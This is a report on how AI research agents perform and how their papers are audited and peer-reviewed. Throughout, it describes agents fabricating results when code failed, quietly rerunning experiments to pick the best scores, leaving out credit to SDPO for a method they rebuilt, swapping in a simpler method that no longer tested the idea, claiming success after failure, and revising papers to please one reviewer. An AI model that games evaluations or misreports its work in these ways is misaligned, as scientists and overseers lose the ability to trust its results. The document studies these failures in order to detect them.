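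4. They managed their resources badly. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credits unspent.
5. They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. No agent got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, though nine of 11 collaborators had predicted before the runs that one would.

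Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more attractive. This seems to conflict with *Into the Unknown*, where all 15 papers by the same model failed the integrity gate. The results differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deliberate distortion, and a paper free of it can still describe a method that differs from its code. They had also told the main agent to check its helpers' work, and it caught all five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported a result. Such checking apparently helps with false numbers, even if it doesn't lead to better research.

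To see whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, they repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent used a real dataset that had shifted, which was better than the mostly artificial shifts in the first run. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Again the experiments were too small and the paper made no new contribution.

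### How far to trust two reviews

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. They studied two papers in five runs, including two pilots and the repeat. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. One of them also co-wrote the original detector paper. The team released the reviews and whatever logs it could make public so that others can check its interpretation.

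Bias could easily lower a borderline score, but it can't explain unspent credits or an ignored page limit. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper, although it was usually more lenient than the human experts. The cause of the failures is less certain. The collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or stuck too closely to an early idea. The study design also required the agents to produce a paper and gave them no way to report that they had no good answer, which may have contributed to the detector agent's sweeping negative conclusion.

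### Four attempts with the agents' own ideas

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four earlier attempts in which the agents also proposed the ideas. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas by combining pairs of papers, planned the experiments and assessed the results, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the papers. People chose the four ideas after asking the scientists who wrote the source papers whether the ideas were good and feasible. These attempts are only loosely comparable to the other two studies, because the scientists commented on the ideas but neither posed the questions nor judged the answers.

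Three of the four attempts failed. One was meant to combine a model that predicts how an environment will change with a planner that searches through possible actions. Training hit time limits with only 1% of the steps complete. Claude Code treated the delay as an error and rewrote the program to use a simpler, more familiar method. The new program could run, but it no longer tested the hypothesis because it left out the planner, which was central to the idea.

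In another case, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison with it meaningless. Trehan and Chopra also found that the agents announced success after clear failures, partly because the agent assessing an experiment relied on written summaries instead of the raw logs.

The fourth attempt tested whether measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning could detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. It found that this method has serious limitations. The resulting paper was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

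One success in four overstates what the agents did alone. People ended most of the failing experiments, noticed that some output in the successful project was degenerate, and helped edit its paper twice, the second time to tone down its claims. The four attempts also can't establish how common each failure is, because each idea had only one or two runs and nobody counted errors systematically. They are useful because the agents showed the same habits as those in the later studies, with older models and a different harness. For example, replacing the planner with a simpler method is the same kind of mistake as replacing 64 filters with 16.

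### Why the same models can beat expert solutions

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems in the Research Entrance Exam, yet none of its 15 papers for *Into the Unknown* met the scientist's full standard. GLM-5.3 won 67 of the 100 exam problems and failed the integrity gate on every paper. The two tests require different work, and because the same models took both, differences between model generations can't explain the gap in results.

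An agent in REE can test every change against a score and would face no penalty for a false claim in its report. *Into the Unknown* instead requires the agent to choose the evidence, decide when it has enough and describe accurately what it did.

A run by Claude Opus 5 shows how the same work can look like a success by one standard and a failure by the other. The run's direction was among those most similar to an REE problem. The model had to invent a better rule for choosing where an automated experiment should measure next, and compare it with two published rules on five test functions. For the strongest outcome, the new rule had to match the final accuracy of both published rules on at least four of the functions, using at most half as many measurements.

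The new rule achieved this on one function. On three others it needed 55% to 57% as many measurements as the better published rule, and on the fifth it never matched that rule. If it had only needed to beat the published rules, it would have succeeded on four of the five functions. The agent noted that changing one setting could have turned the three near misses into successes, but it kept the original setting because choosing one by its test results would have made the comparison unfair.

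The same run had a more serious problem. On the function where the new rule did best, the agent's own versions of the published rules did worse than measuring at random, which contradicted the original paper. The agent tested two explanations, ruled both out and reported that it didn't know the cause. If those versions were faulty, beating them is little evidence that the new rule is better than the published ones. REE avoids this risk because the agent doesn't have to build its own comparison.

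Agents also have trouble judging their own work even when a score exists. On the engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench* (2026), agents often improved their work and usually submitted their best version, but they expected much higher scores than they got. They could also score much higher on the practice cases than on the hidden ones. Telling them to validate their work changed what they did but did not improve their hidden scores. A fixed test can make up for this because it measures the result regardless of what the agent believes. An open question has no such test, so the scientist receives whatever the agent has produced when it believes it has finished.

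A high REE score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can settle a question when nobody has yet defined what a better answer would be.

### Is an all-or-nothing standard too harsh?

A paper could fail *Into the Unknown* by missing a single criterion. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the criteria for completeness and sufficiency. At that rate, it would meet all of 20 independent criteria only about 3% of the time, so zero passes in 15 attempts would be unsurprising even if most of the work was acceptable.

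Some failures were small. GLM-5.3 had to reproduce an earlier model with an average error of at most 0.354, and its error was 0.358. It argued that the difference was within the statistical uncertainty, which was reasonable, although it had used two training runs where the original study used about eight. The auditors counted this as too little backtracking. Nobody knows how often a human team would meet every condition, because no one had pursued these directions before.

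The 90% rule tests this objection. Even under that rule, at most eight of the 135 papers could have passed all three gates: four by GPT-6 Astra, three by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol. The true number may be lower, because the separate results give only an upper limit. Six of the nine agents produced no paper that met 90% of the integrity criteria. The strict rule therefore explains why the total is exactly zero, but the total would still be low under the 90% rule.

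The scientists had also removed some of the harsher requirements themselves. For one research direction, on neural networks that solve physical equations, the draft required two ambitious extensions, a map of where the method breaks down, and proof that the breakdown was fundamental. The final version made all of these optional and let agents change the network's design if they disclosed and tested the change.

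In the shadow evaluations, the reviewers gave an overall judgment rather than following a checklist of this kind, and they could forgive small faults. They praised the detector paper's honest account of its limitations but still rejected both papers.

The objection is strongest against the completeness gate, where a useful study could fail because of a missing log. An all-or-nothing result also hides how quickly agents are improving. Claude Opus 4.8 met 65% of the integrity criteria and 60% of the other criteria, while Opus 5.5 met 90% and 80%. But percentages can overstate a paper's quality because they count every criterion equally. A paper that meets 95% of them but misreports its main result is worse than one with several missing files.

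The judge did not fault 52 of the 135 papers for missing the scientific targets, which may be the most encouraging result for a scientist who wants help rather than a finished paper. Some of these 52 may contain a useful answer that needs repair. But only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity gate, so the scientist would first have to check the code and logs to see which answers came from work the agent had actually done.

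## Audits of whether agents' papers match the work done

An audit of an agent's paper compares the text with the code for the experiments, the logs of which experiments ran and how they ended, and the files containing the results. If a paper reports that a new method reached 81% accuracy, averaged over ten random seeds, an auditor looks for the program that implements the method, ten completed runs, and a file in which those runs average 81%. Reviewers of human research can seldom do this because they don't receive the output of every run, which an agent's workspace usually contains.

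The mismatches fall into four groups, and an auditor needs different evidence to expose each:

- Fabrication means reporting a number or experiment that no run produced. When a coding agent's experiment wouldn't run, it generated simulated results and reported those, as Chen, Xiong and colleagues found in *MLR-Bench* (2025).
- Misattribution means reporting a real number for the wrong experiment, metric or run. One agent in *Beyond fabrication* reported that its quantum circuits needed 1.57 times as many of a certain gate. The 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step had taken.
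- Selective reporting means giving correct numbers but leaving out others that change what they mean. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe agents that repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best scores.
- Wrong interpretation means drawing a conclusion that the numbers don't support. The AI Scientist announced an energy-efficient algorithm after training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had risen. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, point out that it never asked whether a one-second difference meant anything.

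### The audits of 2025

Beel and colleagues tested the early version of The AI Scientist that needed a human-written template. They ran it on GPT-4o and asked it for ways to make recommender systems use less energy. They supplied a working program and two ideas, and the system added ten more. Five of the 12 experiments never ran because of coding errors. The other seven became papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers.

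One of the supplied ideas was e-fold cross-validation, which saves computing by testing a model on fewer splits of the data. The system planned to try two, three, four and five splits, but its code only ever used two, and it never reran the standard method for comparison. E-fold cross-validation then appeared to beat the standard method, when at best it should come close. The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers, which on its own would suggest that the reviewer worked, but it missed the flawed experiments. Its objections were mostly reasonable but concerned lesser faults, such as the use of a single small dataset.

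Chen and colleagues collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and closely examined the experiments for ten of them, which Claude Code carried out using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The logs showed that the agent tended to fill in plausible numbers when a program crashed or a software package was missing. It did so even when instructed not to fabricate anything.

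Human reviewers caught some of these cases by noticing odd numbers, such as a score of 0.65 where random sampling should give about 0.5. An LLM judge that could also read the code and logs caught more.

The rates from both audits are out of date, since the models are several generations old, and they come from only seven papers on one dataset and ten tasks. But the behaviour has not disappeared. According to the trade magazine R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". When researchers traced individual numbers in papers from 2026, however, they mostly found a different fault.

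### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* re-examines the 135 papers from *Into the Unknown*, only 21 of which passed the integrity gate. It first checks which integrity criteria failed across all 540 gradings, four for each paper. Criteria on whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, those on whether numbers could be traced failed 38%, and those against hard-coded results failed only 1%. Typical mismatches were a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and one that claimed ten seeds when nine had run.

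They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. For each one, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three most similar entries in the agent's files, and could open other files too. Of the 256, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The other 211 divided as follows:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result the paper describes | 158 |
| In the files, but belonging to something else | 47 |
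| Not found in the files | 6 |

The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already certified. After the researchers corrected for this, 81% of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but measured something else. Some agents reported a standard deviation as an error rate, or one seed's result as the average of three. Others reported the baseline's score as the new method's.

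The agent quoted some of the six missing numbers from earlier papers and may have calculated others without saving the calculations, so none is a proven fabrication.

Two members of the research team labelled the numbers and agreed on 94% of the 48 they both labelled. When the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers from the earlier batch, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "belonging to something else". The true share of misattributed numbers may therefore be a little higher.

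The finding does not contradict the 2025 audits. "Traceable" means only that a file contains the right number under the right description. Results that an agent's program invents and saves are therefore traceable, and *MLR-Bench*'s simulated numbers could have passed. The 81% is also a share of numbers, so it doesn't measure how often agents claimed work they had not done.

The researchers treat misattribution as a problem of record-keeping rather than intent. That distinction matters for choosing a remedy, but a misattributed result can mislead readers about as much as an invented one. In one paper, the accuracy reported for the proposed method (a fidelity of 0.9992) came from the baseline it was supposed to improve on.

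### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Searching the files for a number is the obvious way to check it. This fails badly on misattribution, because a misattributed number is in the files by definition. In the labelled samples, a plain search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The checker in *Beyond fabrication* therefore also tests whether the words around the number match. It uses no language model and works in six steps:

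1. It extracts numbers from the source of the paper, keeping those with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It stores the nearby text with each one, or the row, column and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It indexes every value in the files that the experiments wrote, along with its label or log line. It leaves out the agent's code, notes and drafts, since a number in a draft is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
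3. It finds the values that round to the number in the paper. A reported 8.04% can match 0.0804.
4. It scores how well the words around each matching value fit the words around the number in the paper, ignoring bulk data.
5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
6. It certifies the number if the best score reaches 0.12 and beats the score of every decoy.

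The score in the fourth step is

score = shared / (√total × √n)

where "shared" is the number of distinct words that appear in both places, "total" is the number of distinct words across the two, and n is the number in the paper's context. Suppose the paper's context has nine words, the file entry has 11, and they share four. The total is then 16, and the score is 4 / (4 × 3), or about 0.33. Dividing by the total stops a long, vague entry from matching everything.

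In one real case, a paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than all the decoys, so the checker certified the number. In another, a paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify it. The annotator independently concluded that the number belonged to something else.

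The word score is the main safeguard against misattribution. The decoys guard against coincidence. In a set of deliberately wrong numbers, they reduce the share that the checker certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the annotators had seen and compared the methods on 129 numbers they had not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable and 35 were not.

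| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable | Not traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 11 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 1 |

Claude finds far more of the good numbers than the checker does, but it also accepts more bad ones. An auditor could certify what the checker can confirm, then use Claude to choose which of the rest a person should look at first.

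### Why "not verified" does not mean false

In the papers held back for the final test, the checker certified only an estimated 23% of the numbers. An estimated 57% of the numbers it did not certify were still traceable. So out of every 100 numbers, about 77 would go uncertified, of which about 44 would be traceable and 33 would not. Accusing the agent over every uncertified number would therefore be wrong more often than right.

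Most of the misses have ordinary causes. When a sentence reports several numbers, many of its words are unrelated to any given one, which lowers the score. A log line with a generic label can outrank the correct entry, and neighbouring results in a large grid can match equally well.

Readers can also trust a certified number too much. The checker confirms only where a number came from, so a number from a faulty experiment will pass. It also skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts and dates, so it would miss the false claims of 400 training rounds and ten seeds that the LLM judge caught.

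The checker is still useful for comparing agents because it missed traceable numbers about as often for GPT-5.6 Sol as for the other agents. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The checker worked on 99 of the papers, and only four of those were Astra's, so Astra's figure is rough.

The LLM judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity nearly as high as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so the researchers hypothesize that it checked the headline results, which were right, and missed weaker support elsewhere. Testing this would require a larger labelled sample of Opus's numbers.

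### Whether another judge would agree

GPT-6 Astra, the judge for *Into the Unknown*, was consistent, with all four of its gradings agreeing on 90% of the criteria. But a judge can repeat the same error, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubric.

The first judge passed six of the 30 papers on integrity. The second passed five of those six and seven others, for a total of 12. The table gives the average share of integrity criteria that the papers failed under each judge.

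| Developer of the agent | Papers | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, which is mildly reassuring, though two random rankings of three groups would match one time in six. The second judge was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, which also made the judge. That could be favouritism, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The two judges also ran in different harnesses, which could account for some of the gap.

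Nobody determined which judge was right on the criteria where they disagreed, so it isn't known whose grades are closer to a human expert's. A pass rate such as 21 out of 135 depends partly on which judge did the grading. The comparison between agents is more reliable than the pass rate itself.

*MLR-Bench* reports a more optimistic result, with its LLM judges' scores differing from human reviewers' scores by about as much as two human reviewers' scores differed from each other. But the comparison covered general scores for qualities such as clarity and soundness, so it doesn't show that a judge will notice a false sentence in a long paper. It also used so few papers that the significance test could have missed a real difference.

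### The best of many near-identical runs

Selective reporting is harder to find than a misplaced number, because every figure in the paper may be correct. Two agents were found to have reported selectively in InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Owen and Bye explain that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. The agents' techniques were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

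After struggling, both agents repeated almost the same training run many times and kept the best scores. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's write-up did not mention them.

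Without the inflated scores, Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out the reruns, the figure fell to 15%. They don't claim to know whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. The test covered only one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

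The checker from *Beyond fabrication* would probably have certified these scores, because each was a real result of the run it described. Sol even had one of the best records for traceable numbers. To find the problem, an auditor needs a list of all the runs, including those the paper leaves out. In *Into the Unknown*, only 5% of the criteria on selective reporting failed, but a judge may easily miss a run that the paper never mentions.

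### Invented, misused and missing citations

Citations can fail an audit too, because the cited work doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the sentence. When scientists checked Kosmos's reports in 2025, they found that more than one in six of the statements based on the literature could not be confirmed. Older systems did worse. *Beyond fabrication* cites an audit of commercial AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in which the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

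An agent's paper can also omit the most relevant earlier research. The seven papers that Beel and colleagues examined had a median of five references, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. The paper on e-fold cross-validation cited none of the existing papers on that method, although they used the same name for it and were in the database the system searched. The system had also judged all 12 ideas to be new, including several well-known techniques.

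That looks like poor searching. InnovationEval contains a more troubling case. GPT-6 Astra, which came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the best score of any agent by rebuilding part of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, though it had searched the code it was given for that name. Such a paper would mislead readers about what was new even if every reference in it were genuine and accurate.

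Better search tools may not be enough to fix this. *SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of models the same tools and a local library of about 12 million paper records. A model with the tools but no special training did very badly on two tests that included matching claims to evidence. After training that rewarded it for grounding its statements in evidence, the same model had the highest citation accuracy of the systems compared on four other tests. However, the judge was the same base model that was trained, so it may have missed some of that model's errors.

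### Which remedies fit which failures

To reduce misattribution, *Beyond fabrication* recommends that agents label their results clearly and insert numbers into the paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them. The paper predicts that this would remove most of the misattribution it found, but doesn't test it. Many of the agents already inserted some values automatically, and automatic insertion doesn't stop an agent from putting the baseline's score where its own belongs.

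Records of abandoned work help counter selective reporting. Beel and colleagues want AI-generated studies to come with the prompts, every change to the code, and the runs the system abandoned. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a useful log of this kind, in which an agent trying to improve a model's ability to follow instructions recorded what it changed and why in each of its 15 experiments.

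The untrained model scored 0.473. The agent seemed to have raised this to 0.52, but its quick test used only 50 prompts and had a standard error of 0.07, larger than the apparent gain. The full test of 541 prompts showed that the gain was not real. A paper that reported only the 0.52 would have looked like a success, but anyone checking the log would have seen that it was not. However, the agent kept this log itself, and a log that the harness writes automatically would be harder to alter afterwards.

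A plan fixed in advance can specify how many runs the agent will make and how it will combine them, which makes extra runs easier to spot. *Beyond fabrication* did this in its own work, setting the checker's passing mark before anyone labelled a number, which is a good reason to trust the 78 out of 85. Agents are less dependable. In *Into the Unknown*, papers failed criteria on whether they followed their stated method 27% of the time. Somebody has to compare the plan with the logs, and the plan needs a date that the agent can't change.

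Rerunning the code exposes reported numbers that the code doesn't produce. It would not have exposed the simulated results in *MLR-Bench* or the e-fold experiment stuck at two splits, because the same program would repeat the mistake. A rerun with new random seeds is more informative, since a score that was the luckiest of many will usually drop. Reruns can take a lot of computing time when the original work took thousands of processor hours, though an auditor may need to repeat only the final comparison. Even reading the files can take too much time or storage, and the checker ran into these limits on 31 of the 135 papers.

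Review by a different model works best when the reviewer can see the files. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer's scores can't be trusted on their own, and adds a review that also examines what the agents produced. Agents can also misuse reviews. R&D World reports that in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had several review tools and gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts. They then cited it in their final reports. The person relying on the paper should therefore receive every review, not just the one the agent quotes.

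## Peer review as a test of AI-written papers

A peer reviewer usually reads only the paper, whereas an auditor works from the code and logs behind it. The reviewer judges whether the question is interesting, the method is sound and the conclusions follow from the evidence. Developers of research agents value this judgment because scientists evaluate one another's work the same way.

### The workshop trial

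In 2025, the developers of The AI Scientist submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and higher than the scores of 55% of the human-written papers. The other two did not reach the threshold.

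The developers then withdrew the papers, as they had agreed to do regardless of the outcome. Sakana AI acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the successful paper therefore did not go through the final step, in which the organisers could still have rejected it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

The paper tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a neural network form new combinations of what it had learned. The penalty discouraged the network's internal representation from changing sharply between one step of a sequence and the next. It didn't help on artificial arithmetic problems, and sometimes made the results worse. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", encourages such negative results.

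People gave the system its topic and chose what to submit, but they did not edit the papers. For the successful paper, they picked one of 25 ideas, one of eight experiments and one of 24 write-ups. They checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code implemented it and ran without errors, and that the formatting was right. The developers argue that this selection only saved money, because the system would have produced the same papers anyway, along with many others. That is true, but someone would still have had to find the good paper among the 24 write-ups, and checking that code implements an idea takes expertise.

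The developers also reviewed the papers themselves. They found mistakes such as crediting a well-known type of network to a 2016 author instead of the two researchers who introduced it in 1997. They judged one paper good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year. The workshop accepted 70%, so about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, thought a mediocre graduate student could have done as well. The student might have needed a semester, while the AI Scientist took up to 15 hours and cost about $140 per paper.

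### Acceptances with more human help

The company Intology soon announced that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of a more selective venue, the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In the announcement, reposted as *zochi publishes a paper*, the company called Zochi the first AI to pass peer review independently at a top-tier conference. According to the proceedings, ACL (2025), the main conference had more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 acceptances, a rate of about 20%.

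Zochi had more human help than the word "independently" suggests. Scientific American reports that people verified its results before submission and dealt with the reviewers. The developers of The AI Scientist, a rival system, say people also steered Zochi's experiments and made its figures.

*The Agentic Scientist* is more open about the human role. It describes a paper written with a development version of its system and accepted as a talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The paper extended Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation. People chose this direction, the benchmarks and the rules for a valid method. The system worked out how to extend the method from two categories to many, ran the experiments and drafted the paper. People then applied the best version to a new set of control tasks, checked the code and results, and corrected the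 text.

By the team's count, the researchers inserted 664 words and deleted 405 before submission, so roughly 84% of the text that the reviewers read came from the system. After acceptance, they inserted another 1,329 words and deleted 630. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. The reviewer who recommended a weak reject wanted clearer notation and wondered whether the paper belonged at a neural-network conference. This was the only paper the team submitted. Its acceptance is good evidence that agents can do much of the work on a publishable paper in co-pilot mode, but we can't tell from it how the reviewers would have judged the uncorrected draft.

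### A conference with AI authors and reviewers

Agents4Science, the conference for papers with AI first authors, took place online in October 2025. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three LLMs scored each complete paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who didn't see the LLMs' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

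The three reviewers had the same instructions but very different standards. The table gives each model's average score and the average gap between its scores and the human expert's for the 79 papers that both judged.

| Reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that the paper had unfinished experiments or showed only the good results. The LLMs did catch some real errors. For example, one paper named two different genes as its main finding. But no human expert read the 174 papers that the LLMs screened out, so nobody knows how many good ones they rejected.

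An automatic search found no problem with the references in 44% of the complete submissions. The rest had at least one reference that the search couldn't match to a real work.

The authors also reported how much of the work AI had done. AI had done at least 95% of every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work involved more human help. The percentages imply that about seven of 59 such papers were accepted, compared with 41 of the other 194, a gap that could still be due to chance.

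### How developers build and test an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer is usually an LLM that receives a paper and a conference's reviewing guidelines, then returns scores, comments and a decision. To validate it, developers give it papers that a conference has already judged and measure how often its decisions match the conference's. They need to include some papers reviewed after the model's training cutoff, because its training data may contain the decisions on older ones.

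The Automated Reviewer in the *Nature* paper on The AI Scientist matches human committees in balanced accuracy, but it accepts about half of the papers that a conference rejected. Because it is lenient, it also rejected only 17% of the papers that the conference accepted, while a second human committee rejected 52%. At these rates, if a conference accepts 32% of submissions, it would accept only about 43% of the papers that the Automated Reviewer accepts.

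An earlier version was too strict. When Beel and colleagues gave it ten human-written papers, it rejected nine, including four that human reviewers had accepted. Human reviewers had rejected the one paper it accepted.

Newer AI reviewers match human decisions more often, but the rate depends on the model they run on. The reviewer in *AppliedScientist* (2026) matched ICLR's decisions on 76.2% of 650 papers with one model and 67.2% with another. For comparison, a reviewer that rejected every paper would match 68% of decisions at a conference that accepts 32%.

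All these tests used papers submitted to ICLR, and a reviewer may do worse on papers by agents. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three LLMs grade 75 AI-written papers. GPT-5.4's grades correlated only weakly with the others', at about 0.32. Fujimura had two models review his system's five papers. Their average scores were 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, and their verdicts on one paper ranged from minor revision to rejection. Both rated the papers higher for correctness than for originality.

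This uncertainty affects one of the *Nature* paper's main claims. When the developers ran The AI Scientist on successive generations of models, the Automated Reviewer gave the newer models' papers higher scores, and the best approached workshop standard. Sakana AI calls this a "scaling law". The trend is too strong to be chance, but it may partly reflect newer models getting better at writing papers that an LLM scores highly.

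A later set of 70 runs by *The Agentic Scientist* allows a partial check of the review scores, because each run also had a measured result. Runs with better results tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.44), but the results account for only about a fifth of the variation in scores.

### ScientistTwo and the reviewer that guided it

AI reviewers have given much higher ratings to ScientistTwo, a system from Google Cloud AI Research. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave the system 107 problems, each from a paper accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. It had to improve on the paper's method and write up the result. It succeeded on 86 problems, with an average gain of 25.2% and a median of 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. A run took about two and a half days and cost around $3,765. As in the Research Entrance Exam, people had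 already found a worthwhile question and a working method.

ScientistTwo sends each draft to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. If the draft scores below 8 out of 10, one agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms and another revises the paper. This can happen up to twice. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the 86 final papers, but its comments had shaped those papers. Nam and colleagues therefore also used a second AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had played no part in developing the system and accepted 72.1% of the papers.

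For 49 of the papers, they measured the effect of each round of revision:

| Version | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| After one round | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| After two rounds | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The first round improved results with both reviewers, so it probably made the papers better. The second improved them only with the reviewer whose comments guided it. The fall in the last column is only two papers, but a system learning to please one particular reviewer would produce this pattern.

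The choice of reviewer also decides whether ScientistTwo looks better than people. Both reviewers judged the 107 original papers as well. Adding up the results by conference gives these totals:

| Papers | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 107 human-written originals | 74% | 88% |
| 86 by ScientistTwo | 92% | 72% |

Nam and colleagues write that ScientistTwo's papers scored above the average for accepted papers at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. This holds for both reviewers, but with the Stanford reviewer the margins are only 0.2 and 0.1 points. ICML 2026 spotlight papers scored higher than ScientistTwo's with that reviewer.

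Human judgments are better evidence. Nine experienced reviewers rated 33 of ScientistTwo's papers at 3.7 out of 5 for readiness for a top conference, and on average judged them equal to the human originals. They preferred ScientistTwo's experiments but slightly preferred the methods in the human papers. This is a strong result for the papers' quality, although the system's developers ran the evaluation and a study rating is not a conference decision.

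ScientistTwo also checks whether an improvement comes from the new idea being tested. In one case, its new method beat the original on five of six measures, but the system dropped it because the gain came from general training techniques.

### What an acceptance can prove

Human committees often disagree about the same paper. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, programme chairs of the conference now called NeurIPS, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with about a tenth of its submissions, the committees disagreed on 23%. A paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

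How much an acceptance says about quality also depends on how selective the venue is. By Bayes' rule,

P(good | accepted) = P(good) × P(accepted | good) / P(accepted)

Here P(good) is the share of submissions that are good. P(accepted | good) can't exceed 1, so acceptance at a workshop that takes 70% of papers can multiply the probability that a paper is good by at most 1.43, however skilled the reviewers are. At a conference that takes 20%, the limit is 5. Zochi's acceptance is therefore potentially much stronger evidence of quality than The AI Scientist's, though it is weaker evidence of what an AI can do alone.

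Readers also need to know how many attempts failed. In the 2021 experiment, one committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other had rejected. If every weak paper has a 17% chance of acceptance, someone who submits six independent papers has a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted. The AI Scientist's developers reported all three of their submissions and used no other venue, which makes their result easier to interpret than an announcement that mentions only a success.

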